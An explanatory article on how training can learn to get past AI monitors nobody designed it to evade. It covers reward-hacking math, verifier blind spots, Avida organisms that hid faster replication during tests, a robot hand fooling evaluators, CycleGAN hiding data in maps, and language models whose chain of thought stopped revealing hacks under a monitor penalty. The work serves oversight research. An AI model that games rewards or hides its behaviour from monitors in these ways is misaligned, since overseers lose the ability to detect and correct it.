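# How optimization finds ways past AI monitors that no human designed

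## How a search can defeat a monitor without anyone planning it

In AI safety, a monitor is a person, program or model that checks what an AI system does and flags unwanted behaviour. It might be a suite of software tests, a second language model that scores the system's outputs (a judge), or a small classifier that reads the system's internal activations (a probe). Developers run monitors on systems in use and also during training, where a flag can lower the system's score. This kind of training is a search that tries many outputs and repeats those that score well. If some outputs contain the unwanted behaviour but pass the monitor, the search can settle on them. The behaviour then continues while the monitor's accuracy drops, which researchers call monitor evasion.

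A search can defeat a monitor even if nobody plans it and the system has no wish to deceive. The reason is mostly arithmetic, starting with how training turns scores into behaviour.

### From scores to behaviour

A language model gives some probability to every answer it could write to a question. The model being trained is called a *policy* because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's probabilities using a *reward*, a number that the developers' scoring rule gives each output. The rule can also subtract a *penalty*. For example, a coding model might receive a point when its program passes the tests and lose a point when a monitor flags the program for tampering with them. Tampering is a form of *reward hacking*, getting high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

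Many language-model experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
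4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of answer $i$ is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. The update depends only on the rewards, so an honest success and an unnoticed hack that both score 1 in the same group get the same advantage.

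Reinforcement learning works in large part because it rewards results regardless of how the model reaches them. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. They placed no constraint on how the model reasoned. It began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same freedom allows a model to learn strategies that nobody wants. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models.

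Many recipes add a restraint, the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The recipe subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward, so that the policy pays for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this combined objective has a simple form:

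$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting probability of output $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output the starting model could never produce stays impossible, but a rare one can become common if its reward advantage is large compared with β. In practice the KL penalty is often weak. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting model. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many recipes for training reasoning models turn the penalty off.

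### A monitor that catches nine hacks in ten

Suppose a coding model can either attempt a task honestly or hack the tests. An honest attempt gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It succeeds 35% of the time, so its average reward is 0.35. A hack gets a reward of 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a fraction $c$ of hacks (its true positive rate), the average reward for a hack is $(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$, which is −0.8 when the monitor catches 90% of hacks.

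If the monitor misses hacks at random, no kind of hack is more likely to succeed than any other, and training shifts the model towards honest attempts. The monitor is also more accurate than this requires. Honest attempts have the higher expected reward as long as $1 - 2c$ is below 0.35, so a monitor that caught only a third of hacks, at random, would still make hacking the worse choice.

Now suppose the monitor misses one recognisable style of hack every time and catches all the others. If that style makes up a tenth of the hacks at the start, the monitor still catches 90% of them in a test on the untrained model's outputs. Hacks are still worth −0.8 on average, but the missed style is always worth 1 and the others −1. Each update acts on individual answers, and the missed style earns 0.65 more than an honest attempt, so training makes it more common.

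The size of this effect depends on β. Suppose 90% of the starting model's attempts are honest, 9% are hacks in a style the monitor catches, and 1% are hacks in the style it misses. Applying the formula from Korbak and colleagues to the choice between these kinds of attempt gives the following policies.

| KL coefficient β | Outputs that are hacks, if misses are random | Outputs that are hacks, if misses are patterned | Hacks the monitor catches, if misses are patterned |
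|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.04% | 22% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 88% | almost none |

With random misses the monitor goes on catching 90% of hacks at every value of β. With patterned misses, a strong KL penalty (β = 1) still lets training cut hacking by more than half, although the monitor now misses nearly half of what is left. At β = 0.1 the model hacks most of the time. A developer who watched only the dashboard would be pleased with that run: average reward has climbed from 0.235 to 0.92, and the share of outputs the monitor flags has gone from 9% to practically nothing. (These values of β fit the example's own scale. Real algorithms rescale rewards and may count divergence word by word, so a coefficient from a published recipe has no row in this table.)

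The example assumes that the monitor never changes and never flags honest work, that the model's skill stays at 35%, and that the model can produce the missed style whenever it "chooses" to. Real training usually raises the model's skill, which narrows the gap in reward, but honest work still cannot earn more than a hack that always gets a reward of 1. The missed style also has to appear in the samples, because an update can only strengthen what the policy has already written. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, sampled 256 answers per step. At that batch size, a style with a 1% chance per answer appears in about 92% of steps. A style with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never appear in 400 steps, the length of their coding runs, in which case the monitor's blind spot would do no harm.

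### Random and patterned errors in real training

Most of the controlled evidence on this point concerns verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether an answer is correct. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, training rewards that answer, just as it rewards a hack that a monitor misses.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, such as a keyword. Random error rates stay constant throughout training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

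Random verifier errors do comparatively little damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write $\rho^+$ for the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ for the chance that it rejects a right one. A wrong answer then receives an average reward of $\rho^+$ and a right one $1-\rho^-$, a gap of $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. GRPO subtracts the group average, so only this gap matters. Noise slows learning by shrinking the gap, but doesn't change its direction as long as $J$ is positive, because right answers still score higher on average. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards.

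That tolerance varies by model. A different model in the same study collapsed when researchers flipped 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. Tolerance of random flips also does not carry over to other errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), one of the more reassuring papers in this literature, notes that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

Egashira and colleagues took a checker that graded decimal arithmetic perfectly, planted errors in it, and trained two small language models against it. Random errors delayed learning but left the final score about the same. When the checker also accepted answers that were close but wrong, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", one model learned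 to open with that word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off below the score it reached with the error-free checker. When the planted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi put the resulting accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with the error-free checker.

Two factors accounted for most of the difference between such runs: how often the pattern appeared before training, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average by the true standard. Common patterns led to collapse when they went with bad answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare patterns that went with bad answers mostly died out. So a blind spot can stay harmless if the policy rarely reaches it, which fits the sampling assumption in the worked example.

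A monitor can make fewer errors and still lead to worse training results, which should worry anyone who certifies monitors by their error rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but training against it went worse. These results come from simple arithmetic and deliberately planted flaws, and natural monitors are messier. Still, Wong and colleagues found in a coding task that simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy.

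Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, approach the same problem through theory. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Training raises $p$. What people want is $p(1-q)$, the share of answers that are correct, and this falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

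where the dots mark rates of change. In words, the loss from accepted answers turning into hacks outweighs the gain from more answers being acceptable. Hacks also contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share can feed its own growth. Moya and colleagues are careful to call this a local result, since conditions shift as the model changes and the growth may stop.

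They also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can detect the problem, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so it cannot guarantee a fix either. Some information about correctness has to come from outside, for example from people who audit a sample of accepted answers.

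### What makes an evasion undesigned

An evasion counts as undesigned here if nobody wrote it into a prompt, a set of training examples or the reward. People did choose the reward, the monitor and the task, and the evasion was rewarded because of those choices.

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that gave no reward to any answer in English, even if it was correct. One model learned to answer in Chinese, as a person might have guessed. The other learned to pad its answers with repeated English words, which interfered with the checker's language-detection software. The researchers had not asked for either method. By contrast, human red teams, who try to make a safeguard fail in order to find its weaknesses, have an attack in mind before they try it.

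The test applies to the evasion, not to the origin of the misbehaviour. Many earlier experiments used prompts or extra training to make a model hack its reward, whereas Wong and colleagues built theirs so that hacking appeared without either. If people prime a model to hack, they have designed the hack, but if the priming contained nothing about the monitor, the search may still have found the way past it on its own. It is therefore useful to ask separately, for any experiment, whether the misbehaviour was designed and whether the evasion was.

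### Telling learned evasion from its look-alikes

A monitor that misses a lot at the end of training may have been poor from the start. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% on a standard mathematics benchmark, even though no policy had been trained against it. Scoring the monitor on the untrained model's outputs exposes this weakness, but only on average. In the worked example, the same check gives a good score of 90% and hides the one flaw that matters. Weakness and learned evasion can therefore overlap. Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a policy can get past a probe. It can move towards errors the probe already made, or it can shift its internal representations so that the probe makes new ones. Either is learned evasion if training against the monitor caused it.

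Researchers can also instruct a model to hide something from a monitor and see whether it succeeds. This tests whether the model can hide it, but not whether training would ever lead it to do so, because the model was instructed to and no penalty selected the behaviour.

Learned evasion is hardest to distinguish from a decline in monitor accuracy that would have happened anyway. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it checked became stronger. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports something similar for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. In two of three environments, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply when the reward covered only the task, and adding the monitor to the reward made the drop worse.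 An experiment on learned evasion therefore needs a second run on the same task without the penalty, in which the same monitor scores the outputs but its scores don't affect training. The penalty can account only for the difference between the two runs. One pair of runs may not be enough, because hacking starts earlier in some runs than in others. Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

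## Early cases: digital organisms, a simulated robot hand and an image translator

Researchers encountered learned evasion well before anyone trained a language model against a monitor. Three early cases are described in enough detail to follow step by step: a population of self-copying programs, a simulated robot hand, and a neural network that turned aerial photographs into maps. The accounts of the first two are anecdotes from people who took part, and only the third includes measurements. None includes a comparison run without the monitor.

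### Organisms that played dead

A digital organism is a small computer program that copies itself. In Avida, a platform for experiments on evolution, each organism consists of a circular list of instructions and a virtual processor that executes them (McKinley, Cheng and colleagues, 2008). Copying sometimes introduces mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Avida also gives the organisms numbers. If an organism performs a useful computation on them, such as adding two together, Avida runs its code faster, so it copies itself faster.

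Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, wanted to switch off that last advantage. He was studying how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and gains in replication speed confused the picture. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes with Ofria among its authors, describe the filter he built:

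1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
2. It measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment.
3. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates should then have stopped improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise. Ofria eventually realised that he had been supplying the same numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those numbers appeared. A mutant that didn't replicate during the test looked no faster than its parent, so the filter let it through. In the main population, where the numbers varied, it copied itself at full speed.

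To counter this, Ofria drew the test numbers from the same random distribution as the numbers in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and the survivors went on to replicate faster.

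This second evasion worked even though the organisms could no longer tell the test from normal life. It also qualifies the earlier point that random misses do little harm. In the coding example, the penalty for a caught hack equalled the gain from a missed one. In evolution, deleting a mutant removes one organism, but a mutant that survives the test can pass its advantage to a growing number of descendants. The test also ran only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a survivor never faced it. Under those conditions, a filter that catches half of the fast mutants may only delay their spread.

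The fix that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. It used no separate test in which an organism could behave differently.

Ofria noticed the problem because he could see replication rates in the main population. The filter's results would not have shown it, since every mutant the filter admitted had passed. That fits the proof by Moya and colleagues that one cannot detect this kind of failure from a training record alone.

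The story has limits as evidence. Zimmer (2005) had already told it in *Discover* magazine, but in his version the organisms stopped processing numbers, while in the later one they stopped replicating. Either response would have kept the measured rate low. Both versions come from Ofria, so they do not corroborate each other, and neither gives the number of runs or how much the rates rose. Lehman and colleagues also picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes are a poor guide to how often such things happen. The diagnosis is more convincing, because changing the test numbers changed what the organisms did.

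Many of the other anecdotes involve flaws in a score, and people often found the flaws by looking at what had evolved. In one, a researcher bred simulated creatures to jump, and some extremely tall ones improved their scores nearly tenfold. Watching them showed that they were somersaulting without jumping. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) has a recent example, in which a teacher asked a student for a video of the best robot from an evolutionary search and saw it exploit a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, which is good advice as long as the picture shows what actually happened.

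### A hand in front of the ball

With the robot hand, the picture was the problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to train systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily write a scoring rule for. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to score behaviour in a way that accounts for those choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the basic model is

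$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise predicted reward, while the predictor keeps learning from people's judgments of new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

The robot hand example comes from OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, whose authors include Christiano, and not from that paper. A robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training optimised predicted human approval, and the people judging the video could not gauge depth well from the camera's view. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which they say addressed this particular problem.

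OpenAI's whole account is a few sentences and an animation. OpenAI gives no figures for how often evaluators made the mistake or how well the robot grasped afterwards, and does not explain how the researchers noticed. The account is good evidence that the failure happened once, but little evidence of how common it was.

Christiano and colleagues allowed only for random human error in their training method, assuming a 10% chance that a person would answer a comparison at random. But the hand's behavior was rewarded because of a systematic error, which people were liable to make whenever the manipulator was in the right place.

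Collecting more judgements would not necessarily have helped, because a person who mistakes hovering for grasping will also approve of the next clip of hovering, and the predictor will learn the mistake more thoroughly. Gathering judgements throughout training does reduce a different problem. Christiano and colleagues found that when judgements were gathered only at the start, the system could learn bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. If people keep judging during training, they can see such behaviour and mark it down.

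Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe this kind of failure mathematically. Suppose a person cares about certain features of behaviour, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. Let $R_\omega$ be how much the person values feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega$ how far the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_\omega$ how far the person believes it is present. Then

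$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

The evaluators of the simulated robot hand wanted it to grasp the object and falsely believed that it had. If the developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret the approval as a preference for grasping and train the robot to grasp. Lang and Forré propose this in theory but have not tested it on a real system. They also concede that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly, which is a large part of the difficulty.

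It is less clear that language models learn to mislead human judges as the simulated hand did. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined a well-known paper that reported this effect (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the paper's reading task, a model had to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers. The re-examination found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story at all. With the full text restored and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had shown no gain. The missing text cannot fully explain the original result, because the newer model showed no reward hacking even when the researchers shortened the stories again.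 The researchers also repeated only one of the paper's settings, without its human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

### A map that carried a hidden photograph

CycleGAN is a neural network system that learns to translate one type of image into another without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs.

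Training applied two checks. Networks called discriminators judged whether each output looked like a real map or a real photograph. A reconstruction check then translated each image to the other type and back again, and penalised any difference from the original. For a photograph $x$ and a map $y$, the penalty was

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The reconstruction check was meant to ensure that the map showed what was in the photograph, because $G$ would otherwise be unable to rebuild it. But an ordinary map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs share the same map, and it doesn't give $G$ enough information to identify the original. To do very well on the check, $F$ had to put the missing details into the map while keeping it realistic enough for the discriminator.

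Chu and colleagues noticed this by comparing a photograph with its map and its reconstruction. The photograph, which the system had not seen in training, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images.

They then tested where the information was:

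- **Contrast.** Amplifying local contrast revealed fine texture in parts of the generated map that looked blank. A real map given the same treatment did not show this extra signal.
- **Noise.** Across 50 photographs, they added random noise to the generated maps. Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Smoother noise, which varied over larger patches, had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some image information, also destroyed the reconstruction.
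- **Edits.** They pasted a tree into a field at two different places, in two copies of a photograph, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, both trees appeared in the reconstruction.

Together these tests show that most of the hidden information was in a faint, fine-grained signal and that $G$ used it. The reconstruction check could not detect this because it compared only the start and end of the round trip.

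The second flaw was that the reconstruction check relied on $G$, which was itself learning to pass the check, whereas Ofria's filter did not learn from the organisms it tested. To see how $G$ responded to hidden signals, Chu and colleagues searched for a small change to an arbitrary map that would make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. They could find one for virtually any map, and the change needed got smaller as CycleGAN's training progressed, which showed that $G$ was becoming more sensitive to the hidden signal.

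The experiment was short, but it measured the effect. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to carry the missing details, but left that for future work. Nobody had intended the original system to hide data, but other researchers later used the effect on purpose. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that uses CycleGAN to hide data.

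### Why none of this required intent

People tend to describe these cases in terms of deceit. Ofria joked that his organisms had said "Let's play dead", OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", and DeepMind (2020) described the hand as having learned to fool a person. Such language is a fair description of the results, but as an explanation it implies an intent to deceive, which none of the systems needed.

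To "recognise" a test, an organism needed only some instructions that responded differently to certain numbers. Mutations produced many variants, and the filter deleted those that replicated faster in the test. Variants that happened to stop replicating during the test survived, and no organism had to represent Ofria or its own deletion. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight or intentions.

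People's judgements affected the robot hand's policy only through a predicted reward. Positions that looked like grasping scored well, so the policy could learn them without any understanding of human vision. In CycleGAN, each training step adjusted the two translation networks, $F$ and $G$, to reduce a numerical error, and hiding details of the aerial photo in the map reduced that error.

A developer therefore can't rule out evasion by showing that a system has no deceptive plan. Language models are a harder case because their training data includes text about tests and monitors, and they may be able to reason about both. Even so, when a model's reasoning stops revealing its hacks after training against a monitor, that change alone is not evidence that the model meant to hide them.

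## Models penalised for what their reasoning revealed

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that reasoning models trained hard against a chain-of-thought monitor kept hacking but stopped showing it in their reasoning (recounted in Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026). Researchers call reasoning *obfuscated* when it no longer reveals the behaviour that follows it. According to *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), earlier demonstrations all ran on closed, internal systems, so outsiders could not repeat them.

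Several groups have since produced the effect in open models. The most detailed experiments are in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues first published in 2026. They also worked out how much a monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning, and proposed a way to keep the reasoning informative.

### Three tasks, each with a loophole

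Each task had a reward that the model could earn without doing what the researchers wanted, and a stricter check that they used only for measurement.

The coding task used MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python exercises with three tests each. The prompt showed the model two of the tests, and a program that passed both earned the reward. A program written to fit only those two tests therefore earned as much as a general solution, and the hidden third test was used to tell them apart.

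For the maths task, the researchers took about 62,000 questions from the BigMath dataset, keeping only those that a small Llama model answered correctly in fewer than one in ten attempts. They rewarded any answer that was correct or was a negative number.

In the third task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement from English into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward depended only on whether the translation compiled, and even an empty statement such as "true is true" compiles. A second language model measured real success by judging whether the translation matched the original.

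Anwar and colleagues count an output as a hack if it earns the reward but fails the stricter check. This definition also includes ordinary mistakes, such as a program with a bug that only the third test exposes. Models trained directly on the stricter check still had "hacking" rates of 7% in coding, 3% in maths and 7% in Lean, so single-digit rates are weak evidence of cheating.

The policies and the monitor were all versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The monitor read the question and the policy's reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the policy was hacking. In the coding task, a verdict of "not hacking" added 1 to the reward, a verdict of "hacking" subtracted 1, and leaving the reasoning blank added 0.5. Training used GRPO, with 16 answers per question, for between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

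### What the penalty changed

The researchers trained separate copies of each policy with different rewards. The table shows averages over the last 100 steps, across three runs for coding and maths and two for Lean. The third and fourth rows show remedies, which are explained later.

| Reward in training | Coding: hacks | Coding: monitor accuracy | Maths: hacks | Maths: monitor accuracy | Lean: hacks | Lean: monitor accuracy |
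|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task + monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Task + monitor + information reward | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
| Task + monitor + true labels | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |
| Stricter check | 7.0% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 90.2% | 7.2% | 78.7% |

In the coding task, hacking under the penalty fell at first, for about 400 steps. Then the policy learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and hacking returned as the monitor's accuracy dropped. By the end, 72% of outputs were hacks and the monitor was right 28.5% of the time, about the accuracy it would have had if it never flagged anything.

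The figures imply that the same monitor caught at least 92% of hacks in the run without the penalty, so most of the collapse in its detection rate on coding tasks must come from the penalty. The penalty did some good, as 25% of the penalised model's programs passed all three tests, compared with 3% without it, although this varied a lot between runs.

Some of the monitor's success in the unpenalised run may have come easily, because it was instructed to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking, and the unpenalised model's reasoning was sparse. A separate language model scored the reasoning for *coverage*, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the final answer it contains. The unpenalised model scored 0.8 out of 4, and the penalised model scored 1.7. The penalised model also wrote the longest reasoning of any of the coding models, and it got past the monitor by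 writing more and making it look like honest work.

Without the penalty, the monitor was already failing in maths (32% accuracy) and Lean (16%), so the penalty accounts only for the further drops to 6% and below 1%.

Anwar and colleagues reproduce a maths output that shows what the evasion looked like. The model was asked how much of a small snowball remains after a larger one has half melted. It worked through the volumes and surface areas, concluded that half was left, and then answered −50. The monitor classified the reasoning as genuine, and taken alone it was, though it was wrong (the correct answer is one fifth). The monitor could not detect that the final answer was unrelated to the reasoning. A check that compared the two would easily have caught this case.

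In maths, the penalised model scored 3.27 out of 4 for coverage and the model trained with the information reward scored 3.33, even though the first hacked 97% of the time and the second 1%. Legibility, or how easily a person could follow the reasoning, was close to the maximum for every model. Anyone who checks for obfuscation by asking whether the reasoning looks clear and complete could therefore miss it.

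When the researchers repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, the monitor's accuracy again fell, from 73% to 17% without the penalty and from 68% to 2% with it. Evasion also still occurred when they replaced the coding monitor with a Llama model.

The maths task with a Llama monitor went differently. The monitor initially raised false alarms on 53% of honest answers. The researchers rewrote its instructions and added a description of the loophole, which cut the rate to 13%. Hacking then stayed low in two of three penalised runs, but in the third the policy learned to evade the monitor and hacked nearly every time. The policy, task and monitor were the same in all three runs, so whether evasion emerged depended on chance. Someone who ran the experiment only once could have concluded that the improved monitor was safe.

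### How much of the behaviour people designed

The hacking and the evasion have different origins in these experiments, and the answer also varies by task.

In coding, the researchers taught the model to hack before reinforcement learning. They had a model write programs for 150 of the exercises, with the aim of passing only the visible tests, and kept the programs that also failed the hidden test. They then fine-tuned the policy on these programs so that it would try hacks as well as general solutions. The examples contained code but no reasoning, and nothing about a monitor, so the researchers did not design the evasion. However, training a model on hacks without reasoning may have weakened the connection between its reasoning and its code, which would have made the evasion easier to find.

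In maths, the system prompt included a statement that solutions involving negative numbers would receive higher rewards. This almost reveals the hack, but again contains nothing about getting past the monitor. It may also help explain why the monitor did badly even without the penalty, because a model that has read the statement can write a negative number without reasoning about it.

Nobody designed the hack or the evasion, and the Lean policy was given no examples of hacking and no hints. The untrained model often mistranslated statements, and training it on whether its statements compiled led it to regularly write ones that compiled but didn't match the original.

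The coding runs best isolate the effect of the penalty, but people had taught that model to hack. In Lean the model found the hack by itself, but the monitor was failing anyway, there were only two runs per reward, and a language model decided which translations were faithful. The experiments are strong evidence that optimization can find its own way past a reasoning monitor, but weaker evidence about how often an ordinary model, trained on an ordinary task, would start hacking and then learn to hide it.

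### How much a monitor can learn from reasoning

Suppose a monitor is given the question $X$ and has to predict whether the output will be a hack, $Y$. The *conditional mutual information* $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is how much reading the reasoning, $Z$, reduces the monitor's uncertainty on average. It is zero if the model writes the same kind of reasoning whether or not it is about to hack.

Anwar and colleagues compare two ideal monitors, one that sees the question and the reasoning and one that sees only the question. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that the first gains by reading the reasoning. They prove that

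$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof has three steps:

1. The gain from reading one piece of reasoning is at most the total difference between the probabilities the monitor assigns to "hack" and "no hack" before and after reading it.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that difference to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
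3. Averaged over all questions and reasoning, that divergence is the conditional mutual information. Because the square root is a concave function, taking the average inside it can only make the limit larger, so the inequality still holds.

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about hacking, for example, reading it can add at most 20 percentage points to a monitor's accuracy. At 0.005 nats the limit is 10 points. For a yes-or-no question, the bound stops being useful above 0.125 nats, where it allows gains of 50 points or more. Guessing the likelier answer is already right at least half the time, so no monitor could gain more than that anyway. The bound matters most when there is little information, because once the information is gone, even the most capable monitor can't learn anything about hacking from the text.

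A monitor needs a lot of information from the reasoning to be highly accurate. If half of all outputs are hacks, it needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%, which is nearly the full bit of uncertainty about whether an output is a hack.

Reasoning must contain information about the output to be useful to a monitor, but that is not enough. The total information it gives about the output is what it reveals about whether the output is a hack plus what it reveals about everything else in the output. Reasoning can therefore predict the output well and still be useless to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues give the example of reasoning that correctly describes a recursive algorithm. Whether the program tends to crash depends on a detail the model settles only when it writes the code.

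Even if the reasoning contains information about the hack, a real monitor may fail to use it. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The monitor may wrongly predict what the policy will do after such reasoning, which they call the *information gap*, or it may predict the output correctly but fail to recognise it as a hack, which they call *elicitation error*. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models. But if a policy wrote its reasoning in a private code, the information gap could be large for every monitor except the policy itself.

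The theory applies to properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests, but not to properties of the model, such as whether it has detected that someone is testing it.

Lost information may not explain the evasion in all three tasks. In the penalised coding and maths runs, the researchers' estimate of the information shared by the reasoning and the output fell along with the monitor's accuracy (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87). In Lean, the two had almost no relationship. Anwar and colleagues write that the penalty reduced the information further in all three tasks, but their figures show this at the end of training only for maths.

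### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Their remedy is an extra reward for reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For output $o_i$, which followed reasoning $z_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

The first term measures how likely the model was to give this output after its own reasoning. The second measures how likely the output was when averaged over the 16 pieces of reasoning that GRPO had already sampled for the question. Suppose an answer of "1/2" has a probability of 0.9 after reasoning that arrives at one half, and an average probability of 0.3 across the group. The estimate is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model would answer −50 with the same probability whatever its reasoning, the estimate is zero. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output, scale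 it and cap it before adding it to the reward.

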